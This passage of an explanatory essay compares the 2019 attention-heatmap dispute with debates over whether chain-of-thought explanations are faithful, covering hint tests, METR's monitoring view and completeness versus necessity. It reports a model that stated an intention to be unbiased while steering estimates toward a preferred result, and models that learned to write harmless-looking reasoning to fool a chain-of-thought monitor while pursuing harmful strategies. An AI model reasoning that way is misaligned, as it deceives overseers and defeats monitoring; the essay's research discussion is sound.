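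The post is right that no explanation can list every influence, but hint tests check only whether the explanation mentions one influence, the hint, which changed the answer. If a judge convicts someone because of an anonymous letter but discusses only the witnesses in the written ruling, the judge can't justify the omission by saying that no ruling can mention everything. Barez and colleagues require a complete explanation to include only the critical causes, not every influence. They also reject the comparison with people because, in critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas people often use chains of thought without such checks.

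An incomplete chain of thought is good enough for some purposes. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports experiments suggesting that chains might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR recommends treating the chain as a scratchpad that the model uses for long calculations or plans, not as a story about its reasoning. This approach is more useful to a developer looking for signs of a harmful plan than to a rejected applicant who wants to know why they were rejected.

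### Comparison with the dispute of 2019

Zaman and Srivastava's main argument resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction between "an explanation" and "the explanation". An unmentioned cause does not prove the stated reasons false, just as alternative heatmaps did not prove the original one false in 2019. The evidence is different, though, because Jain and Wallace did not know what had caused their classifiers' predictions, so each alternative heatmap was only a possible explanation. In a hint test, researchers add the cause themselves and compare answers with and without it. This is closer to planting an invented word in film reviews and checking whether a heatmap highlights it.

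Studies in both disputes lacked baselines. Jain and Wallace did not measure how much attention varies between training runs, and Young did not measure how often answers change without a hint. Hint tests are also harder to score. A formula can compare two sets of attention weights, but someone has to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint, and how they judge it can change a model's score by 30 points.

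The two sides also test different properties, though both call them faithfulness. In the terms of *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), hint tests measure something close to completeness, while Zaman and Srivastava's alternative tests are closer to measuring necessity, which requires that disrupting the chain of thought change the answer.

This difference explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't refute the charge of unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava start from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. If faithfulness comes in degrees, a chain of thought that omits a decisive cause reflects the model's reasoning less accurately than one that includes it. Such an omission is therefore a form of unfaithfulness, though a milder one than inventing reasons.

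As in 2019, the papers differ less in their practical advice than in their titles. Barez and colleagues want researchers to validate chains of thought before using them as explanations, but still use them for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava write that they "do not claim all CoTs are faithful" and recommend combining several tests.

The parallel also fails because a chain of thought contains claims, which can be false. A heatmap can leave "waste" pale, but it can't include a statement that the word didn't matter. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an estimation task in which Claude Opus 4.8 often calculated a result on the "bad" side of a threshold, then revised its assumptions until the estimate fell on the "good" side. In its full chain of thought, it almost always expressed an intention to be unbiased, for example by writing that it should ignore the threshold. Someone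 who relied on that statement would believe something false, so the defence that a summary has to leave things out does not apply.

Finally, developers can reward a chain of thought for looking reasonable, which ordinary training did not do for attention weights. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still pursuing the harmful strategy. Developers can avoid this pressure by hiding the chain from the grader. If the grader sees the chain, harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour, because training may have changed the reasoning without changing the behaviour.
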